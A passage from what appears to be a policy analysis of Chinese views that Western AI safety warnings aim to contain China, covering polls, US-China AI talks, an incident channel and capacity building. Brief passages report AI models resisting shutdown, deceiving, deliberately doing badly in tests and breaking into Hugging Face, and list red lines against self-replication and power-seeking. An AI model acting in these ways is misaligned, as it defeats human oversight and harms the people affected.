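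Some later commentary was more cynical. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology, describes all sides in the American debate as "scrambling to manufacture risk narratives" to control the definition of safety. This comes close to the pretext claim in its view of the risks. But Zhou objects that companies, lobbyists and hardware makers are fighting for power in the United States while the public is left out. Restraining China is at most one of several motives.

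Censorship makes any count of published opinion uncertain. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, notes that the authorities have removed articles asking the government to allow foreign AI tools, or asking whether China is becoming an "AI island". Censors may also suppress hostile pieces, so it is not obvious whether a count would overstate or understate how common the containment reading is.

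### What polls have asked

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University polls the Chinese public on security every year. In its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults, 78.84 per cent said that the core of US strategy was to contain China's development and rise, while 12.95 per cent said the United States wanted healthy competition and 14.88 per cent said it wanted to cooperate. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Respondents to the center's 2024 survey also believed that the United States was trying to suppress China's development.

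These figures show that a general suspicion of containment is common in China, but not that four in five people apply it to AI safety. Respondents weren't asked about AI safety and may have been thinking of tariffs, Taiwan or chips.

The same survey asked how much various problems threatened China, and 44 per cent of respondents rated a technological blockade as a high or very high threat, compared with 30 per cent for uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. CISS does not report how the answers overlap. But if everyone answered both questions, the 79 per cent who saw containment and the 30 per cent who saw a serious threat from uncontrolled AI add up to more than 100, so at least 8 per cent must have believed both. The real overlap is probably much larger.

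Other polls also show general distrust of the United States. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents in 2025 did not consider the United States a friend. Feeling towards the country fell from 37 to 34 on a 100-point scale in late 2025, according to China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*.

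Survey answers also depend on what people have just read. Before asking about the United States, CISS gave some respondents favourable, unfavourable or neutral news reports about trade relations. Respondents who read no report rated the United States 41 out of 100, those who read unfavourable reports 35, and those who read favourable ones 48. A poll on AI taken in the week of Amodei's essay might therefore have found more suspicion than one taken a month earlier, even if few people had changed their settled opinion.

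In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about AI risk, but not about American motives (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). Of these students, 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed it. Only 17 per cent thought that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

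More than a third of these students supported a pause when China was behind and the chip controls were in force. Presumably they either didn't see a pause as a trap or thought the risk was worth taking. Those who opposed it may simply have expected AI to do more good than harm, as 80 per cent of the whole sample did. But the survey is more than two years old, and students at the country's two best universities are not typical of other people in China.

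The Chinese public is also optimistic about AI. Wang cites a KPMG survey in 47 countries in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Optimists may reject a slowdown simply because they want the benefits sooner.

Fear of giving the wrong answer affects all these polls. Corvino and Li paid students through their WeChat accounts, which may have made the students doubt that they were anonymous. Yawei Liu of the Carter Center, who helped write a 2025 survey on foreign relations, said its finding that Russia was among China's closest friends "counters common sense in China" (The Star, *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry and Russian, North Korean*, 2025). Liu and his colleagues suspected that respondents had censored themselves or feared that someone was monitoring the conversation. The same caution would probably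 inflate agreement that the United States wants to contain China, because that is the government's position.

None of these surveys covers whether respondents think Western warnings about AI are sincere, and it is hard to find any survey of Chinese scholars, AI researchers or the public that does.

### Which groups hold which version

| Group | Usual position | How firmly this is known |
|---|---|---|
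| Ministries | Biased-remedy claim, with occasional charges of exaggeration | Well for public statements, hardly at all for private views |
| Security scholars | Biased-remedy claim | Fairly well from signed articles, though nobody has sampled them |
| AI scientists | Concern about the danger itself, seldom any version of the claim | Well for a few prominent people, poorly for the rest |
| Technology media | Mostly neutral before September 2026, mixed since | One study of 61 sources and scattered columns |
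| Online users | Distrust of American companies, often without a clear version | Poorly |

Ministries do not all describe the danger the same way. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements of concern, including one from September 2026 by TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI. TC260 listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown or deliberately doing badly in tests. MIRI is an American institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such signals, but the statement is TC260's own. By contrast, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that the essay Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published that month did not mention human extinction.

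Accusations against the West come mainly from the foreign and commerce ministries, whose job includes answering other governments. Neither the standards body's concern nor the minister's silence on extinction accuses the West, so counting only press conferences would exaggerate how suspicious the Chinese state is as a whole.

Security scholars have the most developed complaints. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers comment on four documents that CSIS had translated by April 2024. In one of them, Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, argue that leadership in AI has become a tool for the United States to maintain its hegemony. They expect generative AI to divide the world into haves and have-nots, and want China to respond to an American-led technology alliance by sharing models, data and training with other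 countries.

Rebecca Arcesati writes that such pessimism became more common in China after Washington began restricting chips. She gives no figures, but if she is right, the controls did more to spread it than the safety debate did. The other three documents, two from the government and one from a research institute under the industry ministry, concentrate on uses of AI and ordinary risks. Huang and Yao also object to American power in AI rather than to American warnings about it, so their article is good evidence of a general suspicion of the United States but not of the belief that safety arguments are a tool of containment.

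Cai Cuihong likewise concentrates on trade restrictions. In an interview on Fudan University's website, she discusses whether Washington might in effect ban Chinese models by blacklisting their developers or stopping American firms from hosting them. Another CISS article criticises American talk of "winning the AI race" and says that no country can manage the most serious risks alone. Dong's account of competing risk definitions comes closest to a theory of the biased-remedy claim. Dong applies it to professions as well as countries, arguing that computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe, philosophers of moral hazards and economists of unemployment, and that each group makes itself more valuable by doing so.

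AI scientists who speak in public sound quite different. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of the most vocal. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, though he later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that still had only rudimentary intelligence.

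The essay finds some of their technical ideas confused, and notes that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. But most of the statements it quotes were in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles statements by prominent experts and finds concern about loss of control and intelligence explosions in both countries. Neither work shows what most Chinese AI scientists think, because both selected people who had spoken up. Singer and colleagues trace China's concern with frontier safety to a small group of scientists.

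Less prominent engineers may be more suspicious, or just less interested. A Chinese writer who brought up AI risk with colleagues in 2023 met curiosity rather than denial, and some would have considered working on the problem if it paid well. The writer found it hard to imagine a Chinese scientist persuading a senior official that American advocates of a treaty were acting in good faith while the US was trying to cripple Chinese AI. The warm response to the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu's post in September 2026 points to anger at Anthropic, but people who comment on such posts are self-selected.

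Any count has to separate people who think the warnings are meant to contain China from people who simply find them remote, like those Lily Kuo described in the New York Times. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every development into a story about approaching human-level AI, whereas Chinese leaders judge new evidence without assuming that conclusion. Thompson also quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to emerge through robots and experience of the physical world. Someone who expects that slower route has less reason to want an emergency brake, regardless of who proposes it.

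Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, gave another reason not to slow down, without accusing anyone of a plot. Thorbecke reported in October that Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

It is also the closest any of these groups comes to the frozen-lead claim, which they rarely state outright. That is surprising, because the claim requires no judgement of American motives. Officials may dislike saying in public that China is behind, and people who believe the claim may think it too obvious to argue for. Its rarity in print is therefore weak evidence that few people believe it.

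### A study that would measure it

A better study would choose its sources before anyone looked for opinions about the West. It could cover ministry statements, security journals, public writing by AI scientists, technology media, and posts on Zhihu and Weibo, from the last quarter of 2022 to the end of 2026. Researchers would search each group for discussion of AI dangers or limits on AI, whether or not the text mentioned foreigners, and draw a random sample from the results. Sampling 100 texts per quarter from each of the five groups would give 8,500 texts over 17 quarters. If about 20 per cent of the texts expressed the containment reading, the margin of error would be about eight points for each group in each quarter, small enough to detect a large change. Where a ministry published fewer than 100 relevant statements, the researchers would read them all.

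Researchers would also have to save online posts soon after publication and check later which had disappeared. If censors removed posts expressing suspicion more often than posts expressing trust, or the reverse, the surviving posts would misrepresent how common suspicion is.

Coders would need to record separately whether the author thinks the danger is real, exaggerated or invented, what motive the author attributes to the people who warn of it, and what the author objects to in the remedy. A text would count as making the pretext claim only if it alleged both exaggeration and an intent to restrain China, so "fearmongering" alone would not qualify. Hu Xijin's post would count as making the biased-remedy claim, and a text could make the frozen-lead claim without mentioning motives. Some texts would make more than one claim. Complaints about chip controls would go into a separate category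 if they did not mention AI dangers, so that the study did not count trade disputes as suspicion of AI safety.

Two people should code each text without seeing the outlet's name, and report how often they disagreed. A coder who knew that a text came from the Global Times could easily see a phrase such as "Cold War mentality" and assume that the text takes the containment reading.

The researchers would need to weight the results in more than one way. An estimate of what the government might accept should count a ministry statement or an article in Qiushi for more than a Zhihu post, while an estimate of what people read should count a post with 200,000 views for more than a journal article with 200. A single average would hide this difference. Because the choice of weights would largely determine the answer, the researchers should also publish the unweighted figures.

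Comparing the same sources over time would help identify what made the pretext claim more common. If it spread after the October 2022 chip export controls, those controls would be the most likely cause. A rise only after September 2026 would point to Amodei's essay or the official response to it. DeepSeek released R1 and Trump returned to office in the same month, January 2025, so separating their effects would require reading the sources more closely.

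Published texts omit opinions that people keep private, so the study would also need a survey. A list experiment can reduce self-censorship. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Americans exaggerate the dangers of AI to hold China back". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the two groups averaged 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 per cent of respondents would agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual would have had to admit it. A statement expressing trust in Western AI safety arguments would need its own list, because that may be the riskier opinion in China.

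The survey could test the three claims by changing one detail at a time in a proposed slowdown. If respondents rated the same danger as less serious when an American described it, that would suggest they believed the pretext claim. If opposition fell sharply once the proposal no longer included chip controls, the biased-remedy claim would account for most of it. If opposition fell only when the proposal let Chinese laboratories catch up before they stopped, people would mainly fear a frozen lead. The survey could reach students, engineers and perhaps scholars, but senior officials would be unlikely to take part.

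## What the suspicion does to official talks and unofficial dialogues

Senior officials don't answer surveys, so their conduct in negotiations is the best evidence of how far they act on the suspicion of containment. Chinese officials have used talks on AI to complain about American technology restrictions, but they have kept attending. In the same years, China broke off talks on nuclear weapons, citing Taiwan.

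### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese objected to the controls anyway and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

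The two governments published separate accounts of the talks. The United States reported that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while China reported its complaint about restrictions. Each government left out the concern the other had raised. They announced no specific agreement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

A suspicious Chinese official could point out that Chhabra, who was offering to discuss safety, had also helped to deny China chips. But the Americans had a sensible reason to keep the chip controls off the agenda, because a day's talk about AI risk could easily have turned into a trade negotiation.

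On 17 July 2024 China suspended its consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, which had been held only once, the previous November. Its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was copying Russia by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes were open. Although the decision had nothing to do with chips, it shows that Beijing will give up talks about a danger it fully accepts to punish Washington for something else. Beijing probably gave up little, since China has far fewer warheads than the United States and is building more.

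Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in almost the same words, but their accounts differed on technology. In the Chinese account, Xi listed China's right to development among four red lines and said that "small yard, high fence", Sullivan's phrase for the chip controls, was no way for a major country to behave. In the American one, Biden said he would continue to prevent advanced US technology from being used against American security.

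The nuclear pledge did not provide for inspections or define control, and neither country was known to be doing what the pledge ruled out. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024. China therefore took at least six months to accept a promise that applied equally to both countries and did not restrict its AI companies.

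### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House's fact sheet on the summit, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Its intended readers were American workers and farmers, so the omission may mean little, but if Washington had lost interest in the talks, Chinese officials could not have cited the fact sheet as evidence that it had agreed to them.

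In July, former US officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were presumably trying to win over sceptical Americans. A Chinese security official who read Chow's article would have had a new reason to send delegates who knew very little.

Beijing said almost nothing before the talks. When reporters asked on 7 September about a possible dialogue within weeks, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, Xinhua reported. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*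 (2026) reports that Bessent called the day a great success. Xinhua's account, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI after three paragraphs on trade. China's Commerce Ministry later described the session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

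The AI talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to people who negotiate tariffs. Bessent's department helped write the November rule on remote access to chips, and China's Commerce Ministry drafted that country's controls on AI exports. These officials are well placed to trade a safety measure for a chip licence, but their work on tariffs and export controls makes it hard for them to persuade anyone that safety is separate from the rivalry.

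Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the eight results. Both governments reported a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

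*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ in small ways. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "in November 2026". The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use it. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense of machines far cleverer than people.

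Officials also described the wider relationship differently. The Chinese wrote of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", while the Americans titled their fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). A title is weak evidence, but this one omits "respect", the word that matters most to a government that complains of being treated as an inferior.

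A reporter then asked the foreign ministry whether a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model and marked a change in China's position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). But Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he also called the dialogue an important pathway towards AI for everyone's benefit. Beijing can accept both formats because it has many potential allies at the UN and is one of two equals in talks with Washington.

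### Shenzhen, and whether the dialogue has met

Both sides made their wishes known before the November exchange. China's appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that belongs to the state broadcaster. The writer had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations and thought the prospects were better than a few months earlier. The post proposes that the two countries first agree on how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also proposes that China take a full part in discussions of AI and that more countries have a voice.

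This agenda is surprisingly practical. It contains no demand for chips, and the writer wants the reporting duty to have consequences, which would bind China too. The social media post is unsigned and doesn't commit the government, but a state broadcaster probably wouldn't publish an agenda that the negotiators found embarrassing.

Bessent set out the American list in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. His list overlaps with the Chinese one on incidents and, more loosely, on testing, because two governments can hardly compare test results until they agree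 on what counts as dangerous.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. At the meeting, the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged, and Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences", according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Beijing made cooperation on AI conditional on access to chips, this would have been an obvious time to cancel or show displeasure. Xi had many other reasons to stay friendly, including the tariff truce, but the episode is still good evidence that the grievance over chips does not necessarily prevent talks.

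Xi asked for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent gave the most concrete account of these guardrails. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". This is far broader than the Lima pledge, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the requirement is weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent insisted that the agreement had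 nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, so they evidently treated the New York talks as the first. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wall Street News' *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) ("When will the US-China AI dialogue first meet?"). Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may regard the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. But five days after the summit, in a photo caption to Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*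 (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the business magazine Caixin still described the next session as due that month.

By early December, it was hard to find any public record of the dialogue holding a separate session with its own delegations and agenda. Most likely, trade officials have discussed AI once and the leaders at least twice, but the dialogue has yet to meet as a standing body. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

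### The incident channel

The channel would have one government promptly warn the other if a Chinese or American model does something seriously dangerous. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

If the channel had existed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one limited to attacks on the other country would not have been used, because the attacker and the disclosed victim were both American companies. A channel for loss of control would have told Beijing about the break-in within days and given it some idea of what OpenAI's unreleased models could do. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a narrow channel that misses the most instructive accidents and a broad one that reveals secrets.

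The containment reading makes the second choice harder for China, because a Chinese laboratory that reported a runaway model would give Washington an argument for further restrictions. The fear is reasonable, since Howard Lutnick had already used an official test of DeepSeek's safeguards to warn people against foreign AI. American companies have a similar worry, because Chinese commentators were quick to use the Hugging Face incident. If both sides expect the other to exploit bad news, both will report late or set a conveniently high threshold for what counts as "serious".

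A channel can also fail because one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments might find it easier to talk after a loss-of-control incident, because neither would have ordered it and neither would need to save face by refusing a call. This is guesswork, since there has been no public report of anyone using the AI channel.

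### What unofficial dialogues achieved

Scientists and former officials kept meeting when governments did not. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin together with Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

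In Beijing the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. In Venice they asked governments to register powerful models and agree on tripwires, warning signs that would trigger action. Chinese scientists endorsed these limits on development while the chip controls were in force. The limits would have applied to every laboratory in the world, and the participants left the trade dispute out of their statements.

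The agreement is easy to overrate. Most people who attend a conference on catastrophic AI risk already believe in the risk. None of the participants could commit a government to the red lines, and no government has adopted them. But the meetings showed that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a list of dangers, which counters the claim that the list is a Western invention.

The exchange between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, is older and closer to government. It began in 2019 and deals mainly with military AI. Participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and in 2024 the two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions are useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in 2026 the two governments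 could not agree on a name for the technology.

There is no public evidence of what changed Beijing's mind about the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. Specialists in unofficial dialogues had discussed the subject for years before the presidents did, but American officials were also pressing for the pledge separately. The link between unofficial dialogues and the 2026 official talks is a little clearer. Yuyuan Tantian consulted core participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue before setting out its agenda for November. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that experts met at Brookings in October to suggest practical steps for the official talks.

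### Fu Ying's argument

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has long been the leading Chinese figure in the exchange with Brookings. After the Paris summit, she set out her position in Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She writes that Chinese concern about AI safety is mostly on two levels. The first is problems from the everyday use of AI in finance, cities, healthcare and research, which regulators and companies are already dealing with. The second is future risk, which requires international cooperation. She then adds geopolitical interference as a third level.

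Fu argues that rivalry prevents the cooperation on which safety depends. When Henry Kissinger asked for the Chinese view in 2019, she replied that people could probably keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if the two countries used advanced AI against each other. She accuses Washington of "consistent" efforts to block China's technological progress, which she says have poisoned the atmosphere. She also thinks the two countries have complementary strengths, with American companies ahead in frontier models and Chinese companies ahead in applying AI to the physical world.

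Fu rejects the claim that AI safety is a pretext for containing China. Like Qing Yuan, she is angry about the restrictions partly because she takes the danger seriously. She also praises Bengio's international report on AI safety and thinks leading Chinese scientists broadly agree with their foreign colleagues.

Fu's account is one-sided, though. She mentions only what "some major countries" have done to close down platforms for cooperation, and leaves out China's suspension of nuclear talks over Taiwan seven months before she wrote. That was a clear case of geopolitics interfering with safety. If cooperation must rise above politics, the principle applies to China's decision too.

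A weaker version of Fu's argument is more useful. The Soviet-American missile treaties showed that countries can make safety agreements without being friends, but each side must believe that the other won't use the agreement against it. Export controls damage that belief even when officials adopt them for unrelated military reasons. Fu is right about the damage, but the meetings of 2026 suggest that it doesn't rule out talks.

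### Does China refuse only what would rank it second?

One reading of the record is that China accepts steps that bind both countries equally and do not restrict its development, and refuses those that would keep it in second place. The table compares the main cases with this reading.

| Step | Same duty on both? | Limit on Chinese AI development | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Yes | None | Attended, and objected to US restrictions |
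| Nuclear arms control talks, July 2024 | Yes, as talks | None | Suspended over Taiwan |
| Military AI "blueprint", Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | Slight, and voluntary | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes | None | Agreed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | None so far | Agreed |
| Humans involved in major military decisions, November 2026 | Yes | Little | Agreed, according to Bessent |

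Four of the six cases fit the first half of the rule. The nuclear talks and the Seoul blueprint do not, because both treated China the same as other countries and China still turned them down. A defender of the rule could argue that the nuclear talks might eventually have led to a ceiling on China's smaller arsenal, but China did not give that as its reason for refusing.

The second half of the rule has hardly been tested. None of the six steps would have locked in any country's lead in AI, and Washington is not known to have offered Beijing a step that would. Trump does not want a slowdown, and Amodei, who does, has no authority to negotiate. The closest test is the 1996 nuclear test ban, which China signed even though it preserved a large American advantage.

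The American record looks much like China's. Trump accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, which required no concessions from the United States, but refused to slow AI development. Most governments prefer agreements that demand little of them, so this pattern doesn't show that suspicion of containment drives Chinese conduct.

### Other explanations

Bureaucratic caution would explain much of it. The foreign ministry ran the Geneva talks, while trade negotiators ran those in New York. In October, the foreign ministry's spokesperson referred a reporter elsewhere for the date of the next session. Officials in this position may be waiting for someone senior to decide who is in charge. Caution would also explain the long wait before the nuclear pledge. Fear of containment doesn't easily explain that wait, since nothing in the pledge threatened China.

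Another possibility is that Chinese leaders do not much believe in the risk. They would then attend AI talks mainly for the sake of the wider relationship, and agree to whatever demanded little of them. The thin Chinese public record suggests this, but Yuyuan Tantian's agenda is evidence against it, because an official who thought loss of control was a fantasy would have little reason to want deadlines for reporting it. Views may also differ within the government, with the people who draft agendas more worried than the people who approve them.

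Finally, China may be bargaining. By complaining about chips at a meeting on safety, it reminds Washington that it expects something in return for cooperating, whether or not any official believes the safety arguments are a trick. This is more plausible now that AI has become part of the trade negotiations. But Xi apparently withheld nothing in Shenzhen, three days after the new chip rule, when a hard bargainer probably would have.

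Each explanation implies different Chinese behavior on the incident channel. If Beijing is bargaining, it would offer firm reporting duties when Washington loosened chip controls and withdraw the offer when Washington tightened them. If the obstacle is bureaucratic caution, Beijing would act once a single department had charge of the subject, whatever happened to chips. If Chinese leaders doubt the risk, they would change their minds after a serious accident in China. If Beijing accepted equal reporting duties but refused any that covered only the most advanced Chinese models, fear of containment would be the best explanation.

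## Capacity building and technology access as China's terms for cooperation

In meetings with American officials, Chinese diplomats object to the chip controls. At the United Nations, they argue more broadly that rules for AI are legitimate only if every country also gains the means to develop it. They use the term "capacity building" for helping poorer countries acquire the compute, skills and models to use and develop AI.

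### Access as part of good governance

At the UN in September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), listed capacity building as part of AI governance, alongside ethics, safety and standards. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, he said that "a biased or selective approach is neither advisable nor feasible". By that definition, a government that tests its own models carefully but won't sell chips to other countries is governing AI badly. Wang also warned against erecting walls and decoupling, and said AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony".

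Tying safety rules to technology access lets Chinese diplomats act on their suspicion of containment without having to prove anyone's motive. They can call a proposed safety rule incomplete if it doesn't come with access to technology. The argument also attracts allies, because most governments have no frontier laboratory of their own and worry about being shut out, even if few care whether Chinese laboratories can buy Nvidia's best chips. Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry, appealed to that worry when he told foreign officials that AI should not become a privilege of the wealthy or powerful, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025).

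The argument has some merit on safety grounds too. A country that can't test a model has to trust someone else's judgment of whether it is safe. If Indonesia and Kenya had more trained evaluators, the world would depend less on tests by American, British and Chinese institutes.

But Wang did not distinguish between kinds of access. A safety researcher could support teaching officials to test models but oppose handing out the weights of the most capable models, because the weights might help someone build a biological weapon and the training would not.

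### The UN resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* without a vote. It had 143 sponsors and American support. Its operative verbs are mostly "encourages" and "calls upon", which bind nobody. The Assembly asked richer countries to provide more training, joint research and technology transfer, but the transfer is to be "on mutually agreed terms", so whoever owns the technology can refuse. The resolution leaves out military AI and creates no fund. Its only firm instruction is for the secretary-general to report, "within existing resources", on the obstacles developing countries face.

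Washington therefore gave up nothing by supporting the resolution. The Assembly also endorsed respect for intellectual property, which American companies could cite against distillation. China got a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and a statement of concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. Beijing often calls unilateral sanctions illegal, so it can cite that statement against the chip controls. The United States could accept the wording because it considers its controls lawful.

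The two governments' agreement did not extend beyond the text of the resolution. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role", then strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had just proposed to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

### Plans and meetings, 2024 to 2025

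In his September 2024 speech, Wang announced China's own plan, with ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. For most of them, China stated only that it is "ready to" work with others. The main exception was a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. On safety, China offered to share its policies and technical methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

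He also proposed a Group of Friends, the UN's name for an informal caucus of countries interested in a subject. Governments can attend without committing to anything. China and Zambia chaired the group's first meeting that December, and more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*.

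Fu Cong (2026) reported in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that by May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives, or two or three for each country at the first meeting. China's target was ten workshops, and other Chinese bodies may have run the rest, so the group's total doesn't show that China missed the target.

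In July 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a broader, 13-point document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. It calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to help poorer ones in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It also calls for risk assessments, testing and shared information about threats. Safety is the tenth point and capacity building the twelfth, and the plan makes neither a condition of the other. Nearly every sentence begins with "we need to" or "we support", without specifying who should act, by when, or who should pay.

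The twelfth point includes a proposal that could have become an exchange of safety testing for market access. Beijing encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", where each would accept the others' test results. A Chinese model that passed an agreed test might then enter foreign markets more easily. China has not explained how such a platform would work, and it lists the idea alongside joint laboratories and training courses as a form of help for developing countries.

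### The World AI Cooperation Organization

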